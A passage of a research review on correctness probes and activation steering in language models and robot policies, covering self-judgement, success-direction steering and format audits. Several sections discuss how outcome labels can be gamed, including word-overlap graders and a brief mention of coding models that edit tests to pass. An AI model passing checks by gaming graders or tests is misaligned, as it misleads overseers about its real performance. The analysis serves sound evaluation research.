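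The selection of conflict cases also lowers scores. Suppose a model's internal estimate of whether its answer is right is accurate 80% of the time and fully determines whether the model says yes or no. The conflict cases are then exactly the 20% in which the estimate is wrong. A probe that read the estimate perfectly would score 0 on them, although it would sort ordinary answers well. Lu's test is therefore demanding, because a probe needs information about correctness beyond what the model's own judgement already reflects to score well.

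The result is less damaging for monitoring than the table suggests, because a model's judgement of its answers is often informative. It matters more for steering. In the example, adding W_truth to an activation moves both coordinates by the same amount, so it pushes the model towards endorsing its answer as well as towards whatever marks correct answers. Lu didn't steer, so the effect of either push on the next answer is unknown. The study also provides little evidence of how often such conflicts arise in normal use, since it kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong and then judged with confidence. For OLMo-3-7B, this left 362 of 1,584 eligible Math pairs. All four models are also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

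### The valence-assent axis

The earlier paper *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) suggests that self-judgement, which may dominate a correctness contrast, is part of something broader than an assessment of facts. Lu, Song and Wang asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed value statements, such as one on legal abortion, and took the direction along which its activations varied most. Positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's final decision.

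Lu and colleagues then derived two more directions in the same way, one from judging whether words were positive or negative and the other from judging whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. Projections onto the value direction correlated at 0.964 with those onto the word direction and at 0.995 with those onto the letter direction. They concluded that the model represents what is good and what is true largely on one dimension, which they named the valence-assent axis. The vectors themselves overlap only partly, with similarities of 0.556 and 0.640. Two directions can order a set of examples almost identically and still differ in components along which those examples barely vary.

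On the alphabet task, Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis better predicted the model's answers or the truth. The AUROC was 0.999 for the model's answers and 0.719 for the truth in Qwen2.5-3B, and 1.000 and 0.706 in Gemma-2-9B. But in Qwen2.5-72B, the largest of the eight models, the axis predicted the truth (0.999) better than the model's answers (0.938), although only 78% of those answers were right. This result comes from one simple task, but it is a reason not to assume that the findings from small models hold in large ones.

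Unlike the 2026 study, this one included steering. Pushing the model towards assent made it more accurate on true statements and less accurate on false ones, and pushing it the other way did the reverse. The model's written reasoning changed too. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". Steering along a success direction that mainly captured assent could likewise make the model argue more confidently for whatever it was about to say.

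### Correctness, uncertainty and stated confidence

Self-judgement is a yes-or-no verdict on a finished answer. Two other studies separated correctness from different kinds of confidence, and their results do not all agree.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, measured uncertainty by how widely a model spread its probability over the four options of a multiple-choice question. They broke the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were more active when the model was uncertain, holding correctness constant, and for features that were more active when it was wrong, holding confidence constant. They found 700 features tied only to uncertainty, 255 only to error and 102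 to both.

Patel and colleagues then switched features off. Removing a feature tied only to error usually did nothing, with an average change in accuracy of −0.03 percentage points. Removing a single uncertainty feature could lower accuracy by as much as 10 points. When they removed 55 of the features tied to both error and uncertainty, accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.91% to 63.01%, while the measure of uncertainty fell sharply, from 0.824 to 0.205. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose by 0.2 points.

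These features were still useful for monitoring, since just three of those tied to both uncertainty and error predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79. The finding about error-only features is less robust, because only 7.5% of them stayed in that category when Patel and colleagues loosened the confidence cutoff. Most of the others were also tied to uncertainty.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) estimated models' accuracy on each question from 50 attempts, then fitted one probe to this accuracy and another to the confidence that the models stated as a number. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with real accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The two probes were close to perpendicular, with a cosine that stayed below 0.04.

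The differences in means gave different results. When the model only rated its confidence, the confidence and accuracy directions had a cosine of up to +0.26. When it had to give a rating and solve the problem in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. A success direction might therefore raise or lower stated confidence depending on the prompt used to compute it.

This only appears to conflict with Lu's finding that correctness and self-judgement overlap, because the studies measured different things. Miao and Ungar asked models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for a number before they had solved the problem, while Lu asked for a verdict afterwards. Miao and Ungar also compared accuracy across questions, so their accuracy direction probably reflects a good deal of question difficulty, which Lu's paired design removes.

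### Truth and correctness directions that transfer

Other researchers report correctness directions that work on new data, which might seem to contradict Lu. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, whether a probe worked on new data depended on the model. The Llama probe beat guessing the majority answer by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on and by 15.2 points on others, keeping 81% of its advantage. The Gemma and Qwen probes did worse on new datasets than guessing the majority answer.

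How well a probe works also depends on the data it was trained on. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes in 11 models separated correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

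Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, got probes trained on a single dataset to transfer to others by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each model answer and trained a small neural network to detect whether the word was accurate. Each answer was equally likely to receive either word, so its length or style could not reveal the label. In three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, networks trained on trivia questions scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. A difference in means usually did worse, and for one model and dataset it did no better than chance.

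This is good evidence against length and style as explanations, but it doesn't rule out self-judgement. A network could succeed by detecting whether the added word agrees with the model's own opinion, which is right often enough to give scores in this range. Most of the transfer results have the same limitation, because the test sets contain few labelled cases in which correctness and self-judgement conflict, and a direction for either would do well on them. These results show that something useful transfers, and Lu's results suggest that much of it may be self-judgement.

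Probes for self-judgement don't always transfer between tasks either. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict the outcome when a model checks its own answer. A probe trained on entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) scored 0.934 on trivia questions, but one trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on entailment.

The best evidence for a correctness signal beyond self-judgement comes from TruthfulQA, where models are often confidently wrong. Cho and colleagues found that their probes did far better on TruthfulQA than the probability the model gave to its answer being true, which is close to Lu's measure of self-judgement. The two tied on standard questions. These findings, along with Llama's result on Math and the 72-billion-parameter model's on the alphabet task, make it likely that activations sometimes contain information about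 correctness that the model's self-judgement does not reflect. In all three cases, though, the evidence comes from within a single task.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, using probes trained on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. The probes mostly failed, with AUROCs around 0.55, on two kinds of conflict, one in which the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, and one in which the prompt told it to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on all the data together did well everywhere, including on the conflicts.

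A general truth direction can exist even when probes trained on one kind of data fail to find it. But the successful probe was trained on labelled examples of the conflicts it was tested on, and success-direction datasets with only pass marks contain no such examples. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

They also steered Llama-3.1-8B along directions of both kinds and measured how far the log-probability of a correct answer exceeded that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one type of data increased this difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which was the better detector across domains, reduced it by 0.07. The gains came mainly on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and steering had almost no effect where it favoured the wrong one.

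## Steering experiments that raise success rates

The best evidence that outcome-based steering works comes from robots. In a drawer-opening task, for example, a robot passes only if the drawer ends up open, so it cannot pass by sounding confident or pleasing a grader. Two research groups steered vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, by comparing their successful and failed runs. Both groups raised average success rates by about 20 percentage points. Studies of language agents and question answering found smaller gains, and models can more easily earn some of the success labels in those studies without the intended skill.

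### Filtering a robot's activations

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* that robot models often represent a task correctly but fail to produce the right movements. They therefore steered the action expert, the part of the model that generates movements. For each task, they recorded 15 runs and sorted the activations by whether the run succeeded.

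Instead of subtracting one average from the other, they built a filter from each group, called a conceptor:

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the group's covariance matrix, I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and a is an adjustable setting. Along a direction with variance λ, the filter multiplies the activation by λ / (λ + a⁻²). It keeps directions in which the group varies a lot and nearly removes the rest. The steering filter combines the two groups:

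C_steer = C_success AND NOT C_failure

If the success filter keeps a share s of some direction and the failure filter keeps a share f of it, the combined filter keeps 1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1). With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, that is 0.82. With s and f both at 0.9, it is only 0.10. The last step blends the filtered activation with the original:

h′ = (1 − β)h + βC_steer h

At β = 0.1, a common choice in the study, the first of these directions shrinks by 2% and the second by 9%. COAST therefore weakens even the directions in which only successful runs vary, but it weakens all other directions more.

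This is not a success direction in the usual sense, because Miao and colleagues subtract each group's own average before computing R, which discards the difference in means between successes and failures. The filter would not preserve a feature that every success has to the same degree and every failure lacks, because that feature does not vary within either group.

They tested each filter on the same task with new starting conditions, such as different object positions. The table shows average success rates for the simplest version, which applies one filter throughout. π0.5 is a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, GR00T N1.5 is from NVIDIA, and Diffusion Policy is a robot controller without a language model.

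| Model | Tasks | Unsteered | Difference in means | COAST | Random filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, partly trained | LIBERO-10 (10 household tasks) | 43% | 47% | 76% | – |
| π0.5, partly trained | MetaWorld (26 tabletop tasks) | 58% | 68% | 80% | 55% |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa (7 kitchen tasks) | 40% | 42% | 55% | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 75% | 58% |
| Diffusion Policy | RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 45% | – |

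Steering with the ordinary difference in means raised success rates by 2 to 10 points, and COAST raised them by 13 to 33. On a real robot, with 15 trials on each of three tasks, COAST raised the average success rate by about 40 points. Fine-tuning π0.5 on its own successful runs lowered its average on all three simulated benchmarks.

The largest gains in simulation came from partly trained models. A fully trained π0.5 almost always succeeds on LIBERO-10 and MetaWorld, so Miao and colleagues steered earlier versions, in one case after 2,000 of 30,000 training steps. Steering may have brought out ability in these versions that further training would have brought out anyway. The RoboCasa models were fully trained, and steering still raised their success rates by 13 to 16 points.

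The random filter shrinks activations by the same amounts as COAST, but along random directions. It slightly lowered the average success rate over all 26 tasks, which is good evidence that the choice of directions matters. Results on single tasks are much less reliable. The random filter raised success at hammering from 33% to 80%, close to COAST's 87%. Across the ten MetaWorld tasks for which Miao and colleagues list separate results, it raised the average from 36% to 61%, while COAST reached 79%. It must therefore have lowered success considerably on the other tasks.

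Steering can also help when there are no successful runs to learn from. On four MetaWorld tasks, another robot model had failed all 16 attempts, so Miao and colleagues used only the NOT-failure part of the filter, which weakens directions typical of failure. The best setting reached a success rate of 38% on one task, 12% and 6% on two others, and 0% on the last.

### Gains from steering towards failure

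Lei and colleagues instead tested a fully trained π0.5 on tasks they had made unfamiliar by changing the background or moving the objects. For each of 15 tasks, they collected up to ten successful and ten failed runs and trained linear probes to detect failure. A failed run often starts well, so they labelled its steps as failures only from the point where the arm left the space that successful runs had passed through. They then steered along the probes' weights, at the token position in each layer where the probe best predicted failure on held-out runs.

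Lei and colleagues searched for the best steering strength on each simulated task, then ran 150 trials per task. Average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, and 12 of the 15 tasks improved. Steering along the difference in means instead gave an average of 62.6%. Steering along one random direction gave 44.0%, but they do not report whether they also searched for that direction's best strength and sign. On a real robot, successes in 50 attempts rose from 12 to 22 at removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 at unplugging a USB connector.

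Lei and colleagues chose by trial whether to add or subtract the probe's weights. The weights point towards failure, so one would expect to subtract them, but in 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and both real-robot tasks, they added them. Those six simulated tasks gained 28.6 points on average, compared with 17.2 points for the nine where they subtracted. Success at putting milk in a basket, for instance, rose from 19.3% to 72.7% when they pushed activations towards what the probe had learned to classify as failure.

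Lei and colleagues suggest that the direction encodes some factor that each task needs in the right amount, and that some runs have too little of it and others too much. Alternatively, failed runs may contain more of something useful, such as corrective movements after a bad grasp. In either case, a direction can separate successes from failures and raise the success rate without representing success.

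One of these vectors raised success from 39.3% to 90.0% when the robot was told to pick up alphabet soup after the objects had changed places. Without steering, the robot often took the butter. In another version of the task, where the robot tended to confuse the soup with salad dressing, the same vector lowered success from about 59% to 46%. The vector may have steered the robot away from butter without making it any better at following the instruction. A different vector, for putting a bowl on a plate, transferred to a second version of its task, raising success there from 62% to 86%. In both versions, the robot usually failed because its grasp was inaccurate.

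### Language agents that keep searching

*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) steered three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters through text-based tasks, such as finding an object in a simulated house, heating it and putting it away. The models first made 16 attempts at each training task, and the researchers extracted contrasts from these attempts in two ways.

Between-attempt contrasts compare a successful attempt with a failed attempt at the same task, using the activations at the last token of each. Within-attempt contrasts need only a failed attempt, so the agent can learn even from tasks it has never solved. They use simple rules to identify the steps in which the agent repeated a command or triggered an error message, then compare the average activation over those steps with the average over the rest.

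For each new task, the system retrieves the eight most similar training tasks, pools their contrasts and uses the main direction of variation as the steering vector. It uses within-attempt contrasts if successful attempts at the retrieved tasks were unusually long, and between-attempt contrasts otherwise.

On the household tasks, steering raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 39.6% to 56.7%, Qwen3-4B's from 30.6% to 40.3% and MiniCPM3-4B's from 23.9% to 31.3%. The average score over four benchmarks rose by 3 to 6 points. Written step-by-step workflows taken from past attempts did better than steering on average in all three models, and combining the workflows with steering did best.

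Retrieving similar tasks seems to have been important. When Zhao and colleagues instead used a single difference-in-means vector for a whole benchmark, Qwen3-8B still improved on the household tasks, from 39.6% to 47.0%, but its score on a simulated shopping site fell from 46.3 to 20.7. They report no results for random vectors, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the direction.

To find out what the vectors contained, they broke Qwen3-4B's activations on the household tasks into 16 features and had another language model label them. A feature labelled as systematic searching was active in 60.0% of the steps in successful attempts and 38.9% in failed ones. A feature labelled as declaring the task complete too early was active in 8.0% of the steps in successful attempts and 40.0% in failed ones. In one heating task, the within-attempt vector amplified the search features and suppressed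 premature stopping. The between-attempt vector strengthened early planning and object placement, and the agent finished in 14 steps instead of 33.

This explanation of the gain is plausible, but it rests on one worked example and on machine-written labels. An agent that keeps looking will find more objects, even if it plans no better. Persistence is part of doing these tasks well, but it would waste effort when the object isn't there. Zhao and colleagues did not test impossible tasks.

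The timing of the between-attempt contrast is also a problem, because at the last token a successful agent has just finished the task, while a failed one has given up or run out of turns. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 99.6% accuracy on the household tasks, but that accuracy may reflect how the attempts ended as much as how the agent worked.

### Fewer misconceptions on TruthfulQA

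Cho and colleagues used their correctness probes for steering as well as detection. For Qwen2-7B, they fitted a direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617. They added or subtracted the direction at every token in one layer, scaled to at most a quarter of an average activation's length.

The error rate was 61% at the strongest negative dose, 56% without steering and 52% at the strongest positive dose. The two extremes differed by 9.1 points, but less than half of that was an improvement over the unsteered model. Cho and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more models, each time using a random direction and a direction at right angles to the learned one as controls. The table gives the fall in error rate, in percentage points, from the strongest negative dose to the strongest positive one.

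| Model | Learned direction | Random | Right-angled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction had a positive effect in all six models, which is unlikely to be luck. But with 617 questions, the standard error of each figure is nearly 3 points, so the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B are weak evidence on their own. In Gemma-2-2B, both controls changed the error rate more than the learned direction did, but with the opposite sign.

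The grading is a bigger concern than the sample size. A program counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's list of correct answers than with its list of incorrect ones. Steering could therefore raise the score by changing the model's wording. For example, if the correct reference answers contain "no" or "not" more often, a model that denies more claims could score better even if its answers are no more accurate.

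Cho and colleagues had reason to distrust this grader. In a separate test on 300 questions, word overlap and a language model agreed poorly when used to grade Qwen2-7B's free-form answers. They decided that they could not use free-form answers to reliably measure how well their probes detect errors. The steering result depends on the same kind of answer and the same word-overlap grading.

### How easily each label can be gamed

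The studies differ most in their criteria for a pass. The table is ordered roughly from the labels that are hardest to game to those that are easiest.

| Task | What decides a pass | How to pass without the intended skill |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots (Miao and colleagues, Lei and colleagues) | The physical result, such as a latched microwave door | A lucky or rough movement |
| Simulated robots (the same studies) | The simulator's check on the state of the objects | The same, or a gap in the check |
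| Household tasks in text (Zhao and colleagues) | The simulator's check on whether the agent reached the goal | Opening every container instead of planning |
| Single steps within a failed attempt (the same study) | Rules against repeated and invalid commands | Commands that are new and valid but useless |
| TruthfulQA (Cho and colleagues) | Word overlap with reference answers | Wording that resembles the correct references |

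A simulator's success check is strict but imperfect. In the MetaWorld tasks, a run succeeds if the check passes at any moment, so a run may still pass when the object slides through the target and out again. LIBERO-10 avoids this problem by checking the final state. Neither simulator gives credit for movement that only looks competent, whereas text can get credit for word overlap just by resembling a correct answer.

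The rules for single steps, by contrast, do not measure success, so a vector built from them can only push the agent away from repetition and errors. Zhao and colleagues then measured the effect on whole tasks, which is a fair test because the final score does not use the rules.

### What a higher success rate leaves open

With a strong label, we can tell that the steered robot opened more drawers, but not whether it became more capable in general. Few of the experiments tested tasks other than those the researchers had used to fit their vectors. Zhao and colleagues came closest, since they always built vectors from other tasks in the same environment. Lei and colleagues report that one vector transferred and another did harm. Cho and colleagues used new questions, but only from TruthfulQA.

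Miao and colleagues report that filters from one robot task often improved performance on another, especially when the two tasks had similar failures. But some of their figures cannot be right. They list a gain of 67 points on a task that the unsteered model already completed 80% of the time, so their transfer results need checking before anyone relies on them.

Steering can also have side effects that success rates don't measure. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that moved abruptly under strong, fixed steering, sometimes badly enough to spoil the task. Neither of the two robot studies reports force, collisions or smoothness, so a steered robot could succeed more often while handling objects more roughly. Miao and colleagues checked 18 tasks that the unsteered model usually completed and found no drop in success, but they used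 a filter built from successes alone and reported the best of six settings for each task.

Even a large gain in success rate can come from a single habit. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) steered a navigation robot with a vector for reasoning before acting, built without reference to success or failure. In more than 40 real-world trials, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. The comparison overstates the benefit of steering, because an operator switched it on only after the unsteered robot had failed, which gave the robot a second chance. Still, a vector built from successes and failures could produce a similar gain if it mostly captured this one habit, and the success rate alone would not show that it had.

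We also learn little about cheating from the robot experiments, because their tasks offer few ways to cheat. On coding tasks where the model can edit the tests, COAST would build its success filter from both legitimate passes and passes obtained by cheating.

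## Audits that change the answer format while the vector stays fixed

Steering can raise a language model's score by changing the form of its answers as well as their content. Researchers can separate these effects by keeping the vector fixed and changing the answer format. A gain that comes from the content should survive the change.

### Reassigning the letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on NormBank, a collection of judgements about social norms. For each item, the model has to classify a behaviour in a setting as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat should be labelled "expected" for the chef and "taboo" for the engineer.

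One audit built a vector towards "expected" and away from "taboo" using prompts that listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The vector was the mean activation on expected items minus the mean on taboo items, measured at the last token before the answer. The audit then kept the vector, its layer and the steering strength fixed, and reassigned the letters on new items. In one version, A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal.

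Steering should now favour A over B if the vector represents the idea of something expected, but should still favour C over A if it represents the letter. Gao and colleagues measured both effects as changes in the difference between two letters' log-probabilities. On this scale, a change of 4.63 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 100. The table shows averages over three pairs of labels and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

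| Meaning of A, B and C | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original lettering, the two measures are identical by definition, so an ordinary evaluation would show a strong effect without showing its cause. In all five new letterings, steering favoured the old letters more than the intended meaning, and in two it pushed the models slightly away from the label it was meant to promote.

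The vectors did contain some meaning, though. If a vector only raised one old letter and lowered the other by the same amount, a shift of 3.00 towards the old letter would come with a shift of −1.50 in meaning when A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. The measured shift in meaning was only −0.33.

Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, steering favoured the old identifier (C, or its counterparts Z and 3) more than whatever was now in the old row. The effect was much weaker with new identifiers. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with digits. Averaged over all these formats, steering shifted Qwen2.5-7B more towards the meaning than towards the old identifier, unlike the other three models.

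When Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs of items that a model had classified correctly without steering under all six letterings, the old identifier still had the larger effect on average. Confusion about the new lettering therefore doesn't explain the result.

### The part of the vector that acts on the letters

To find out which part of the vector was responsible, Gao and colleagues calculated which small changes to an activation would most increase the model's preference for one letter over another. Most of these changes lay in a space of 4 to 16 dimensions, out of several thousand. They then split each vector into the part inside this space and the part outside it, and steered with each alone.

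The part inside the space had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the old-letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%. Most of a vector can therefore have almost no effect on later layers, as the theory allows.

Removing the letter part did not leave a vector for the meaning. The whole vector shifted probability towards the intended meaning by only 0.018, and the remainder alone shifted it by 0.006. Computing the vector at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the options, also removed nearly all of the old-letter effect but did not produce a larger effect on meaning.

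The experiment is a severe case because it always paired each label with the same letter, so the difference in means captured the letters as well as the labels. Gao and colleagues then averaged the vectors from all six ways of assigning letters to labels, so that no label was tied to one letter. With the averaged vector, steering favoured the meaning over the old identifier in Llama and Gemma, and the old identifier kept only a small advantage in Mistral.

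On the usual test, which kept the original lettering, the averaged vector had a much smaller effect than the ordinary vector (1.26 compared with 4.62). But when the models answered with the label words, it had a larger effect than the ordinary vector (3.91 compared with 2.85). An experimenter who chose between them by their scores in the original format would have picked the vector that was worse at promoting the meaning.

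### Other tasks and open-ended answers

The old letters do not always have a larger effect than the meaning. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On average, the old letters had the larger effect in all five new letterings, but in Qwen the meaning had the larger effect in all five. On Social Chemistry 101, where the task is to judge whether an action is bad, ok or good, the meaning had the larger effect on average every time.

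The choice of layer may explain part of this difference. Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models about halfway through their layers for Social Chemistry, but about three quarters of the way through for the other two datasets. On NormBank, too, the meaning had a larger effect than the old letter at the halfway point and a smaller one in later layers.

They also took three vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had built from multiple-choice questions and compared their effects on multiple-choice and open-ended answers. Three language models scored the open-ended answers from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings. The refusal vector strongly raised the probability of the refusing option but did not increase refusal in open-ended answers, where the score changed by −0.13. The sycophancy vector had no effect on the probability of the sycophantic option but raised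 sycophancy in open-ended answers by 1.11 points. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both formats, although in open-ended answers the increase was clear only in the larger of the two Llama 2 models.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports the same pattern for sycophancy and refusal but a different one for hallucination. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Damaged text may explain the increase. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge can mistake for hallucination.

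### Does COMPASS add ability?

A similar question arises for COMPASS, the method with which Dutta and colleagues raised mathematics scores by steering attention heads that favour the openings of correct answers ("To" rather than a dollar sign). To find these heads, they counted how often each token came first in correct answers and in wrong ones, and called the difference Δp. They then gave each head the score

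score = Δp · (Wδ)

where δ is what steering the head adds to the residual stream, and W is the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token.

The effect of steering depended on which heads were chosen. Llama-3.1-8B solved 40.8% of competition problems without steering. When Dutta and colleagues chose the heads whose activations best predicted correctness and steered them along their correctness directions, accuracy fell to 23.6%. Steering random heads from the same part of the model in the same way gave 41.1%.

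The position of the heads supports the explanation that steering only gets the model to write out its working. In one Llama setting, all the chosen heads were in the last of the 32 layers. Steering there can change the next token, but it affects the computation behind later tokens only through the text already written. The model must therefore solve the problem with its ordinary computation, helped by the steps it has written.

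The length and accuracy of the answers fit this explanation. When Dutta and colleagues told Qwen3-4B not to show its working, its answers to grade-school problems averaged 68 tokens. Steering raised the average to 138 tokens and accuracy from 76.2% to 89.8%. An ordinary step-by-step prompt gave 92.3%, and steering with a vector computed from step-by-step and direct prompts, without correctness labels, gave 88.3%. Llama's steered scores on three benchmarks were within two points of its scores with a step-by-step prompt.

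Dutta and colleagues describe the effect similarly, saying that steering makes the model begin to derive an answer instead of stating one. They say the method elicits reasoning and don't claim that it teaches the model anything new. They argue that the vectors capture a property of the model because the vectors also work on new benchmarks, but a habit of writing out steps would also carry over to new problems. On the harder of the two new benchmarks, Llama improved only from 21.5% to 22.7%.

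The Qwen result also shows that an outcome label can reward behavior the designer did not ask for. The grader checked only the final answer, and steering raised the score by making the model show its working despite an instruction not to.

A simple control would be to start the answer with "To" without changing the activations. Dutta and colleagues do not report this test, but researchers studying a different kind of steering vector have run it.

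### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers can train a steering vector directly on outcome labels instead of subtracting averages. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added a vector, initially zero, at every layer and left the model's weights unchanged. As the model attempted mathematics problems, reinforcement learning adjusted the vectors to make correct answers more likely.

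The vectors did nearly as well as training the whole model. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66.0% to 87.2% with either method. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.6% to 73.8% with vectors and to 78.9% with full training. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has. But their argument assumes that a steering vector can only strengthen existing features, which is close to what they conclude.

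Some of the gain may also come from formatting. The reward required the correct answer to appear inside a particular box command, so a model that starts at 0.6% may be solving some problems without boxing the answer.

In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) studied what such vectors do by training one at a time, each at a single layer. Over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% when it sampled answers without steering, 29.4% with a vector at the last layer and 43.8% after full training. The researchers examined the last-layer vector with the logit lens, which lists the words a direction makes more likely. The top word was "To", and the vector raised its probability mainly at the start of the answer.

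They then put "To" at the end of each prompt and ran the model without any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured opening was "Step", and the gains were smaller. When that model always output its most likely next token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. In both models, optimising for correct answers had led to an opening that produces written reasoning, as it had with COMPASS.

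An opening word does not explain all of the gains. In Qwen, vectors at the best middle layers reached about 40%, well above the last-layer vector. The vector at the second-to-last layer also made "To" more likely, but it changed later words as well, such as "solution" to "calculations", which may keep the model from finishing too early. Sinii and colleagues could not say exactly how the middle-layer vectors work, so some of their gain may come from better reasoning, not only more reasoning.

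### When steering works

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had already found this dependence on answer format in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, which tested steering on 40 multiple-choice datasets in two models that are now old. For several datasets, steering moved nearly half of the questions away from the intended answer. They had shuffled the answers so that the intended one was equally often A or B, and "Yes" or "No" where that applied, but steering still often worked much better for one letter or word than for the other. The favoured one differed between datasets. Balancing the data keeps a letter from dominating the average, but later layers may still respond to the vector differently depending on the answer format.

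Later studies that tried to predict when steering will work disagree about whether it helps for the positive and negative examples to be far apart. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. It worked better when the activations of positive and negative examples overlapped less along the vector, as measured by d′, the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. It also worked better when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions.

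*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that simple measures of separation strongly predict success in several model families, but notes that this is only a correlation.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of famous people, and had another model score its written answers. They found a correlation between separation and the average score that was indistinguishable from zero (−0.045).

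The two results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things. Braun and colleagues divided the distance by the spread and measured the change in one answer token. Bas and Novak measured the level of a trait in free text, at doses that often made the text incoherent. They also describe separation in two ways, once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between the trait scores of the examples. If they used the trait scores, their result doesn't show how separation in activation space affects steering.

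Studies of probes give another reason for caution. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to admit when a hint in the prompt had influenced them. Across four kinds of hint on a set of science questions, the effect of steering was unrelated to how well a probe detected such admissions, measured by AUROC. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested directions for several kinds of failure on medical questions. The directions largely overlapped, and steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

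Neither separation nor probe accuracy takes the later layers into account. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) therefore used a measure that involves the model's output. It applied the logit lens to the activation at each layer and checked whether the most likely word was already the correct answer. Across 24 simple concepts, such as which continent a place is in, this measure's rank correlation with the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In one model, a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering the early layers had no effect.

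Billa's tests all required a single-word answer, so a vector could succeed by making that word more likely. A success direction that mainly makes answers more likely to open with "To" could do well on the same kind of test. Experimenters can therefore use Billa's measure to choose a layer where steering will change the output, but not to determine whether the change reflects greater skill.

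## Experiments on directions for confidence and expected success

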